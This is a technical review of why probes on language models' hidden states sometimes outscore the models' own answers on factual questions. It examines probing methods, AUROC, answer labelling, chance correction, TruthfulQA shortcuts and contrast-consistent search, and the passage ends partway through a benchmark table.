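# Gaps between probe accuracy and generated-answer accuracy on factual questions

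## What is compared when a probe outscores a model's answers

A language model sometimes gets a factual question wrong even though a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's intermediate values as input, can pick out the right answer. The probe–generation gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's own answers on the same questions.

Researchers disagree about the size of the gap. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found cases where a model kept generating a wrong answer while a probe picked the right one, and Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured a gap in all three models they studied. But Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced most of the gap in a logic task to one misplaced yes-no threshold. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do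 Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, found that on three of their four benchmarks, the best reading of the output beat their reading of the model's internals. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group compared.

### From a question to a written answer

Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, and the dataset's reference answer (the gold answer) is Volvo Buses. The question is harder than it looks because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

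Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then updates these lists in turn, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list for token $t$ after layer $l$ is called a hidden state, $h_{l,t}$. A model with 28 layers produces 560 hidden states for a twenty-token question, each typically a list of a thousand numbers or more.

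After the last layer, the model compares the final token's hidden state with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the program appends the most likely token and repeats the process. Under sampling, it draws each next token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

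Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable answer. Suppose "BMW" has probability 0.5 as a first token but then splits evenly among five endings, while "Volvo" has probability 0.4 and always stops there. Greedy decoding starts with "BMW" and produces an answer with total probability 0.1, even though "Volvo" is four times as probable. A single generated answer is therefore a rather noisy measure even of the model's output probabilities.

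Decoding alone does not explain Gemma's error on the B58 question. Gemma gives the complete answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples.

### The same question with an answer attached

A probe needs no generated text. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the general idea: train a classifier to predict some property from a model's internal representations. For factual questions the property is correctness. The researcher writes out the question with a candidate answer after it, formatted as if the model had just produced that answer, and runs the model over the text once. The hidden state at a chosen layer and token, usually the last token of the answer, goes into a logistic regression:

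$$p(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the hidden state and $b$ is a constant. Fitting the probe means finding the $w$ and $b$ that best separate correct from incorrect answers in a labelled training set. The model's own parameters do not change.

The choice of training pairs matters. Gekhman and colleagues used 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question, which they sampled at a high temperature to make unlikely tokens more likely. They wanted the probe to distinguish between answers to the same question. Pairing a model's typical right answers with its typical wrong ones, they argue, risks a probe that detects only whether the model can answer the question. Invented wrong answers carry a different risk, since the model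 assigns them low probability and the probe may learn to detect that instead of falsehood. They did not test whether either problem occurs. They fitted one probe per layer and kept the layer that did best on a separate development set. *LUMOS* (2026) follows nearly the same procedure.

The choice of which token to probe can affect the result as much as anything else. When Orgad and colleagues let Mistral-7B-Instruct answer trivia questions in full sentences, probes did best on the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, and worse on the sentence's last token.

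Some probes use only the question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) predict whether a model's answer will be right from its hidden state before it generates any token. Such a probe is useful for flagging likely errors, but it cannot choose among candidate answers to a question because it gives them all the same score.

A probe also needs test questions it was not trained on. Kirin (2026) reports in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that earlier results on the same model were too high, partly because rows built from the same source item appeared in both the training and test data. Splitting the data by question removed the problem.

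### Scores from the output side

The model's output can rate a candidate answer too, and there are several ways to make it do so. The most direct is the probability of writing answer $a$, with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, in reply to question $q$:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below one, so long answers tend to score lower. Taking the $n$-th root corrects for length but can introduce errors. For the B58 question, it raises the wrong answer "BMW Group" to 0.114, just above "Volvo" at 0.110.

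The other common score, P(True), comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The prompt asks whether a proposed answer to the question is (A) true or (B) false, and P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A. Like P(a|q), it uses only output probabilities, but it tests whether the model recognizes a correct answer rather than whether it produces one.

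Gekhman and colleagues publish all of these scores for the B58 question:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | P(a\|q) | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |

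Two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs. P(a|q) scores the correct answer higher in three of them, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight. Gekhman and colleagues call the share of pairs ranked correctly K. But the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than 0.5, so if it were used as a yes–no classifier with the usual cut-off, it would reject all six candidates, including the two correct ones.

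AUROC, the most common measure in this literature, also does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Researchers usually compute it over a whole dataset, so separating easy questions from hard ones can raise the AUROC.

AUROC and accuracy can differ widely on the same data. Villuri and colleagues asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions were valid. This task tests logic rather than factual recall, but the arithmetic is the same for factual questions. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, yet the difference between its YES and NO logits ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%.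 Comparing the probe's AUROC with the model's 50% accuracy would mix two measures and ignore the AUROC of 0.887 already available from the model's output.

### Who decides that an answer is correct

Every number so far depends on how answers were labeled correct or incorrect. Kadavath and colleagues labeled answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA by string matching, and Orgad and colleagues generally counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer before any wrong alternative. Another method, which takes more compute, is to have a second language model judge whether the generated answer and the reference answer mean the same thing.

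Gekhman and colleagues checked their judge, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, against 1,080 answers that they had labelled by hand. They estimate that exact matching finds only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question, while the judge finds practically all of them. Exact matching still scores above 98% on accuracy because wrong answers outnumber right ones by about 60 to 1, so labelling accuracy alone is weak evidence that a method finds the correct answers.

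Poor labels can widen the gap without any change in the model. If a string match rejects a correct paraphrase, the measured accuracy of generated answers falls, but the accuracy of a probe tested on gold answers and fixed wrong alternatives does not change. Poor labels can also inflate a probe's accuracy directly. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions and labelled them by keyword overlap, the labels partly depended on the answer's wording, so a probe could predict them from traces of that wording. Stricter judging cut the share of answers marked correct from 15.7% to 5.5% and changed which predictors worked. Kirin found a more obvious labelling problem on school mathematics problems, where many answers marked "wrong" had been cut off by the token limit.

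### Why the accuracies do not subtract

Suppose a model writes the correct answer to 30% of a set of open-ended questions, and a probe picks the correct answer 70% of the time when shown it alongside one wrong alternative. The 40-point difference is misleading because the model has to produce an answer, while the probe only has to choose between two.

But a coin would get 50% on the probe's task and practically nothing on the model's. Imagine a chooser with exactly the model's 30%, which gets those questions right and flips a coin on the remaining 70%. It would score

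$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

so 35 of the 40 points come from the format of the test. Running the sum backwards, a score of 70% corresponds to 40% of questions known and 60% guessed, which leaves a gap of 10 points. With four options the same chooser would score 47.5%, so even two probe results are hard to compare if the number of options differs.

Researchers correct for chance in different ways, so their corrected figures cannot be compared directly. In one analysis, Kadavath and colleagues rescale accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and perfect accuracy stays at 1, which turns 70% on a two-way choice into 0.40. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) subtract the score of the best blind strategy, which turns the same 70% into 0.20.

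Neither correction accounts for how hard the wrong option is to reject. The assumption that one either knows the answer or flips a coin is crude, since one can often rule out an alternative without knowing the answer. Davidson and colleagues give the example of "The capital of France is Banana", which is far easier to reject than the same sentence with "London". For this reason, Gekhman and colleagues took their wrong candidates, including "BMW", from the model's own samples.

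The probe is also trained on questions marked right or wrong, 2,000 of them in Gekhman and colleagues' case and as few as 50 in Armstrong and colleagues', while the model typically gets an instruction and no examples. With a clean split between training and test questions, the labels can't supply the facts being tested, but they do teach the probe what counts as correct and where to draw the line. In the logic experiment, four worked examples in the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81.4%, most of the way to the probe's 89.8%.

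### Comparisons that hold something fixed

Comparisons that change one thing at a time avoid these problems and give sounder evidence. One design keeps the candidate answers the same and changes only how they are scored. The B58 table does this for a single question. Orgad and colleagues did it with Mistral-7B-Instruct's own answers to TriviaQA questions. A probe on the answer's tokens reached an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.75 for the best score from the logits and 0.74 for P(True). A probe on the last generated token reached only 0.71, lower than both of those scores.

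The choice of output score can also reverse the result. Armstrong and colleagues tested 12 models on three general-knowledge benchmarks, giving 36 combinations. Their hidden-state direction beat cloze scoring, which rates each answer by how probable its text is, in 34 of the 36. But it lost in all 36 to the best method that shows the model lettered options and reads the probability of each letter.

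A second design uses no probe and asks the same question in different answer formats. Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, then tested each fact with both an open question and a yes–no check. The models could verify a fact before they could generate it, and at some stages verification was well above chance while generation was near zero. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a yes–no check needs one choice between two tokens and an open answer needs a whole sequence. Format can also lower a score when a model doesn't answer in the expected form. In the logic task, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.8% when it answered freely and 94.3% when the program allowed only YES or NO, largely because 113 of its 1,200 free answers contained neither word. A comparison between a probe and free text will include such format effects without showing them separately.

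The remaining design samples a set of answers and changes the rule for picking one. Both rules pick a written answer to the same question, so their accuracies can be compared directly, although the probe still has the advantage of labelled training data. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question. Averaged over three models, the answer with the highest P(a|q) was correct 22.3% of the time, and the answer the probe scored highest was correct 23.7% of the time. At least one sampled answer was correct for 44.3% of the questions.

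## Questions that invite common misconceptions

Gekhman and colleagues gained 1.4 points by choosing among sampled answers with a probe instead of by probability. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, reported a gap of about 40 points between probe accuracy and generated-answer accuracy for LLaMA-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Part of the contrast arises because Li, Patel and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer falsely.

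### Questions chosen to make a model fail

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and it answered that you may develop arthritis. The paper calls this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that the model's training text makes likely. Training rewards a model for predicting human writing, so a model that predicts better can answer less accurately where people often repeat a mistake. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but useless description of mirrors, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

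Questions that invite misconceptions are a natural place to look for a gap between probe accuracy and generated-answer accuracy. For example, web text both repeats and debunks the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so a model may have learned both versions and may generate the more common one when it answers.

Lin and colleagues wrote all 817 questions themselves, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. They first wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tested each one several times on the largest GPT-3 model with random sampling, and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned from the filtering to write another 380, which they did not test on the model.

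This filter removed questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, but no similar step removed questions that a probe would get right. The gap between probe accuracy and generated-answer accuracy will therefore tend to be wider on the remaining questions than on ordinary ones, at least for models that make the same mistakes as GPT-3.

In the main test, the model writes a free-form, one-sentence answer by greedy decoding, and a person judges whether it is true. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether answers were informative. The best version of GPT-3 gave true answers 58% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 21% of the time. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87%.

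There is also a multiple-choice test, in which the model sees one option at a time. The program computes the probability of each true and false reference answer given the question, P(a|q), and the score is the true answers' share of the total. No model did significantly better than random guessing.

The reference answers are open to some dispute. An outside checker who saw one true and one false answer to each of 100 questions disagreed with the labels on 7% of them, though Lin and colleagues suspect some of these disagreements were the checker's mistakes.

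### Where the 40 points come from

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, which are components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. Each head outputs a short list of numbers. Li and colleagues ran the model on TruthfulQA questions with a reference answer attached, and trained a separate linear probe on each of the 1,024 heads' outputs at the last token to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was 83.3% accurate. Reporting the best of 1,024 probes slightly overstates accuracy, but a single probe on all the heads together reached 84.4%.

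The paper defines the gap as probe accuracy minus generation accuracy. Probe accuracy is the share of question–answer pairs that the probe labels correctly. Generation accuracy is supposed to come from the model's output. The paper gives three output scores for the unmodified LLaMA-7B, but none of them produces a gap of 40 points.

| Output score for LLaMA-7B | Value | Best head (83.3%) minus this |
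|---|---|---|
| Written answers judged true | 31.6% | 51.7 points |
| Truth score multiplied by informativeness score | 30.5% | 52.8 points |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 25.7% | 57.6 points |

A gap of 40 would need an output score of about 43%. It is clear which kinds of quantity are being compared, but subtracting the published figures doesn't give 40.

A larger problem is that probe accuracy and generated-answer accuracy have no common chance level. Random guessing labels half of the question–answer pairs correctly. Always answering "false" would get about 56% right if the pairs keep the dataset's average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question. Free answers have no chance level, since giving no answer scores 100% for truth and repeating the popular belief scores close to zero.

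The same coin-flip correction as before gives a rough estimate. If LLaMA-7B knows the 31.6% of questions that it answers truthfully and guesses on the rest, its score on a two-way test would be

$$0.316 + 0.684 \times 0.5 = 0.658$$

and the best head's lead would shrink from 51.7 points to 17.5. On a scale where guessing counts as zero, that is a lead of 35 points.

A coin flip is a poor model of a misconception, because someone who believes that cracking knuckles causes arthritis will choose that answer when offered it. If LLaMA-7B preferred the false option on every question it answered falsely, it would score 31.6% on the two-way test, and the full 51.7-point gap would remain. The written answers are therefore compatible with a gap of about 17 to 52 points on the two-way test.

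The multiple-choice score is easier to correct because it has a chance level, roughly 20% if each question has one true answer and four false ones. After rescaling so that guessing scores 0, the model scores about 0.07 and the probe 0.67. Here the correction leaves the gap almost intact. But like any score based on P(a|q), the multiple-choice score depends on the answers' length and wording.

Li and colleagues also used the probes to change what a model writes. During generation, their method shifts the outputs of a limited number of heads along directions associated with true answers. This raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%, but made its answers less helpful. The directions therefore affect the output, but they don't necessarily contain the answer to any particular question. The method applies the same directions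 to every question, and steering the model away from popular beliefs in general would also raise its score on a benchmark of common misconceptions.

### The same yes–no task for probe and output

A cleaner comparison tests the probe and the model's output on the same items, with the same chance level. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with LLaMA2-7b-chat, a later model of about the same size. Each method had to label question-answer pairs as correct or incorrect.

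One study trained two kinds of linear probe on TruthfulQA, a logistic regression and a mass-mean probe. The mass-mean probe subtracts the average hidden state of the incorrect items from that of the correct ones and scores new items along the resulting direction. To measure accuracy from the model's outputs, the researchers either asked the model whether an answer was "correct" or "wrong" (self-evaluation) or applied a tuned cut-off to the answer's average log probability per token. They also fine-tuned the whole model as a judge.

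| Method | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Average on eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Answer probability | 56.0% | not reported |
| Self-evaluation | 63.0% | 63.3% |
| Mass-mean probe | 77.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned model | 79.5% | 56.5% |
| Logistic probe | 82.3% | 54.4% |

On TruthfulQA, the logistic probe beat self-evaluation by 19 points. This is close to the 17.5 points from the coin calculation, though the agreement may be luck because the models differ. It is also about half the figure Li and colleagues reported. The comparison is still between a trained probe and a prompted model.

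The last column covers the other datasets, which contain trivia, science questions, news summaries and story endings. Self-evaluation did as well on these as on TruthfulQA, but both probes fell nearly to chance, which is harder to reconcile with the probes detecting truth in general. The fine-tuned model's accuracy dropped almost as much, so at least part of the problem comes from the training data rather than from the use of hidden states.

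Liu and colleagues conclude that the probe had fitted patterns specific to TruthfulQA. They are probably right, although a misplaced cut-off could also bring accuracy close to chance.

Adding 41 datasets from other kinds of task to the training set recovered much of the lost accuracy. The logistic probe then averaged 69.2% on the same eight test datasets and the mass-mean probe 70.5%, against 64.8% for self-evaluation. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so variety mattered far more than quantity. The remaining lead depended heavily on the model. The mass-mean probe beat the better output score by 12.8 points in Mistral-7B but by only 1.2 points in LLaMA2-13b-chat, where self-evaluation already reached 72.7%. A 19-point gap on TruthfulQA is therefore a poor predictor of the gap on other questions, even for the same model.

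### Fifteen models in 2026

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, extended the comparison to fifteen open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They made 1,634 claims from TruthfulQA, each a question with a candidate answer. They also used four other datasets: Geometry of Truth (short factual statements), BoolQ (yes–no questions about a passage), RTE (sentence pairs where the first may or may not imply the second) and IMDB (film reviews, each with a claim about whether the review is positive).

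After each claim, they added "Is this claim true?" and ran the model twice, once with "Yes" appended and once with "No". Their probes used the final-layer hidden states at the appended word. The output score was the probability of "Yes" with no examples in the prompt.

For each model, they then kept the half of the items on which it was most confident, with a probability of "Yes" furthest from 0.5. This is a demanding test for a probe, because a model's answers should be most reliable where it is most confident. On this half, they subtracted the output's AUROC from the probe's. The table gives the median difference across models.

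| Dataset | Mass-mean probe's lead | Logistic probe's lead | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +0.18 | +0.30 | 39% |
| Geometry of Truth | +0.03 | +0.13 | 12% |
| RTE | +0.051 | +0.019 | 26% |
| BoolQ | +0.021 | +0.116 | 17% |
| IMDB | +0.008 | +0.073 | 18% |

Both probes beat the output on TruthfulQA in all fifteen models. The last column largely explains why the leads there are so much bigger. Suppose a model gives a flat yes or no to each confident item and makes errors at the same rate $e$ on true and false claims. It accepts a share $1-e$ of the true claims and a share $e$ of the false ones, so its AUROC is

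$$\frac{1 + (1 - e) - e}{2} = 1 - e$$

With an error rate of $e = 0.39$, the output scores 0.61 and a perfect probe could beat it by 0.39. With BoolQ's error rate of 0.17, the lead could be at most 0.17. Real probabilities are graded, so these limits are approximate, but they show that a probe can add little where confident answers are usually right.

However, a probe may not do much better even when the models make many errors. On RTE, the models got 26% of their confident answers wrong, but the logistic probe's median lead was only 0.019. RTE has just 277 items, so each model's result is noisy.

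The 39% may not all be misconceptions. Gorbett and colleagues found that the models' outputs lean towards "Yes", which adds errors on false claims of every kind. In a related test, they removed this lean by matching the share of claims each model's outputs accepted to the share accepted by the probe they were compared with. Two models still both accepted the same false TruthfulQA claim more often with outputs (21.0%) than with mass-mean probes (10.2%), so the lean does not fully explain the probes' advantage on these questions.

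The leads also differed greatly between models, which the medians don't show. On TruthfulQA, they were only 0.03 and 0.06 for Llama-405B, the largest model, but 0.36 and 0.44 for Gemma4-31B. Gemma4-31B's probes also led by 0.28 and 0.45 on Geometry of Truth, which contains statements as simple as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two." A model of that size can almost certainly judge such a statement, which suggests that the probability of "Yes" was a bad measure of what it could answer. Gorbett and colleagues prompted every model without its usual chat format and with reasoning turned off, which may have hurt some models more than others.

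More convincing evidence comes from models whose output was about as accurate as the probes on the simple statements in Geometry of Truth. The probes led by 0.02 or less there for Llama-8B, Llama-70B and Olmo3-7B, but on TruthfulQA the logistic probes led by 0.25, 0.12 and 0.35. A badly chosen answer format can't easily explain a gap that appears only on misconceptions.

Newer models may also have trained on TruthfulQA, which has been public since 2021. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions to match its misconceptions category and checked that people could not tell them from the originals. Of the twenty models they tested, some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones, and GPT-4 scored 11 points higher. Memorised answers would raise the accuracy of generated answers and so narrow the gap with the probe. They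 could also help the probe if familiar answers produce a detectable difference in the hidden state, so the net effect is hard to predict.

### True answers that look different from false ones

A probe can also succeed on TruthfulQA by detecting style. If true answers tend to differ in form from false ones, a probe trained on labelled answers will learn to use that difference, whether or not the difference tracks truth elsewhere.

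TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice options had obvious shortcuts. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden. One shortcut is to choose the odd one out, because several false options often repeat the same myth in different words.

In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's creators responded with a version that has one true and one false option per question. Where possible, they chose false answers similar in format and length to the true ones. They doubted that models had been exploiting the shortcuts, because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the longer list. This is weak evidence, since guessing also scores higher with two options.

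The new version has shortcuts too. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to choose between the two answers without seeing the question. It chose correctly on 83% of the pairs held out from training.

That matches the accuracy of the best head in LLaMA-7B, but it doesn't show that the head was detecting style. Choosing between two answers is easier than labelling one on its own. A fine-tuned language model can also use factual knowledge to recognise, without seeing the question, that "Coughing can help stop a heart attack" is false.

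*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) tested whether answers could be classified as true or false without factual knowledge. It described each answer by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its number of words, their average length, and how often words repeat. A logistic regression on these features labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. Negation contributed most to this accuracy, which fell to 62.5% without the count of negations. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. This difference is natural for questions about myths, since the correct reply is so often "No".

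The accuracy achieved with these six features is a better baseline for judging a probe than chance. It is 6 points higher than the accuracy of LLaMA2-7b-chat's self-evaluation, even though the features use no information from the question or any hidden state. About a third of the probe's 19-point lead over self-evaluation could therefore come from surface form. The remaining 13 points do not necessarily reflect factual knowledge either, because a hidden state contains far more information about wording than six numbers do. This split is only a rough guide because the two studies prepared their answer sets differently.

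In the fifteen-model comparison, if the output's AUROC on confident TruthfulQA items is about 0.61, as in the simplified calculation, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.715 would score about 0.10 higher. The median logistic probe scored 0.30 higher than the output. Simple style differences like these could therefore produce a noticeable gap on their own, but probably not one as large as Gorbett and colleagues measured.

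Style would also explain some of the failure to transfer. An opening "No" helps a probe judge answers about myths but not news summaries. Probes that relied on it would do well on TruthfulQA and drop towards chance on the other datasets, as Liu and colleagues' probes did.

Namjoo and colleagues tested the objection further by changing the cues. They first removed the pairs that contributed most to the stylistic difference, which left 476 of 790 and lowered the six-feature classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. They then trained larger classifiers on either the full or the cleaned set and tested them on 131 new misconception questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answer had the negation, the hedging or the extra length. The project page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that a classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% after training on the full set, well below chance, and 45.0%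 after training on the cleaned set. A classifier based on Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.5% and 58.0%, respectively. Five of the nine types of classifier scored significantly higher after training on the cleaned set.

A score of 26.7% means the classifier tended to pick the answer that looked true even when it was false. Training also rewards a probe for learning these cues from the same answers, while a zero-shot output score has no labelled examples to learn them from. Stylistic differences in the training set therefore tend to widen the measured gap, and reversing the cues at test time directly measures by how much.

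## True–false and multiple-choice questions

When a probe and a model choose from the same short list of answers, random guessing would give both the same expected accuracy, so their scores can be compared without correcting for chance. The comparison can still be unfair because the probe usually gets labelled examples that the model does not, and the result depends on how the researcher reads an answer from the model's output. The measured gaps vary widely, and on some tests the model's output is more accurate than the probe.

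### A truth direction found without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without labels. They answered each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", so one version had to be true and the other false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the hidden states that classifies one version as true and the other as false.

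The most obvious difference between the versions is the last word, so CCS first subtracts the average "Yes" hidden state from every "Yes" version and the average "No" hidden state from every "No" version. A linear probe then assigns the versions probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

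The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero.

This loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so CCS could never score below 50%. Under this rule, a direction unrelated to truth would average about 52% on 400 questions, a small advantage that disappears when the direction is good. A more serious worry is that some property other than truth may also split the pairs neatly, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out.

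The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten datasets. For the "balanced" column, Burns and colleagues moved the cut-off on the model's output until half of its answers fell on each side. This needs no labels, but it relies on the two answers being equally common. The last column shows the accuracy of a logistic regression trained with labels.

| Model | Output | Balanced output | CCS | Labelled probe |
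|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

CCS beats the plain output by 8.4 points on average. Balancing the output by moving the cut-off reduces that lead to 4 points, and excluding T5 reduces it further, to just under 2 points.

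Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the mean because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. After this training, T0's output was exactly as accurate as its labelled probe, at 90.5%. The overlap with the test questions inflates T0's output accuracy, but the 26-point difference between T5's labelled probe and its balanced output comes from a comparison that favours the probe, since only the probe learned from labelled examples of the task.

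Few of these datasets test facts recalled from memory. The others include product reviews, news topics, story endings and questions about a supplied passage, so the results mostly show how well a model judges text in its prompt.

Another experiment looks more like a case of a model writing false answers while its hidden states still separate true from false. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each test question. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's balanced output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' behaviour, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop rather than the false answers. CCS also maintained its accuracy only on hidden states from the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that reads the question. On those from the decoder, which writes the answer,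 its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

### Short factual statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tested facts using 6,084 statements labeled true or false, covering cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. For most topics, they took a true statement from a table and made a false one by substituting a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

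Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, which kept it from learning the test topic's facts or sentence templates. At the best of the five layers tested in each language model, the probe labelled 83.0% of statements correctly for Llama-2-7B and 71.0% for OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model.

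Azaria and Mitchell compared probe accuracy with the model's own outputs only for OPT. When the prompt included three or five labelled statements from the same topic, OPT's true–false answers were about 54% accurate. Comparing the statement's probability after "It is true that" and after "It is false that" gave 56%. OPT's probe was 15 to 17 points more accurate than these two methods. Subtracting OPT's 54% from the 83% accuracy of Llama's probe would give a gap of 29 points, but that compares two different models.

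Even the smaller figure depends on the layer, since the probe scored between 64% and 69% at the other four layers. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced the best results for both models to within half a percentage point in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, but accuracy fell when they made the test harder.

A bias towards answering "true" probably doesn't explain OPT's low accuracy. OPT did favour "true", but Azaria and Mitchell corrected for this by counting a statement as true only if its ratio of "true" to "false" probability was above average, and accuracy stayed near chance. In the logic task that Villuri and colleagues studied, by contrast, the output ranked the conclusions well and only the threshold was wrong. OPT wasn't trained to follow instructions, so it may have handled the question format badly, in which case a newer model might show a much smaller gap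 on the same statements.

Probes can have a misplaced threshold too. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT write 245 sentences making factual claims, about half of them true, and applied the probe they had trained on the statement collection. At the 28th of OPT's 32 layers, the probe's AUROC was 0.76 but its accuracy was only 64%, because it tended to classify too many sentences as true. Choosing a new threshold using 30% of the sentences raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

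### The right option and the option the model picks

With more than two options, a probe can learn to name the correct one directly. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the same hidden state, taken at the end of a prompt such as "The correct answer is (", just before the model names an option. The right-option probe learned to predict the correct option from the benchmark's labels. The picked-option probe learned to predict which option the model would choose by greedy decoding, whether or not it was correct. Each computes one score per option,

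$$s = W^\top h + b$$

and the highest score wins.

Models often favour a particular letter or position, which could create a gap that has nothing to do with the question. Park and colleagues therefore showed each question with its options in several orders. They also tried 32 combinations of instructions, answer formats and option symbols, and kept the one that spread the model's answers most evenly over the options. This makes the comparison fairer, but a prompt chosen for accuracy might have raised the model's score.

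The table gives the accuracy of two open-weight models, the right-option probe's lead over each model, and the share of questions on which the probe and the model chose the same option. GSM8k contains school mathematics problems, and BBH contains mixed puzzles. MMLU covers academic subjects, ARC-Challenge covers school science, and PubMedQA covers biomedical research. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes.

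| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe's lead | Agreement | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's lead | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 47.8% | +2.5 | 60.3% | 32.6% | +4.1 | 53.7% |
| BBH, algorithmic | 51.0% | +4.4 | 69.6% | 45.1% | +5.5 | 62.1% |
| BBH, language | 61.1% | +5.1 | 69.8% | 59.6% | +3.9 | 73.9% |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 78.5% | 58.6% | +3.4 | 77.9% |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8% | +0.2 | 95.9% | 74.0% | −0.6 | 90.5% |
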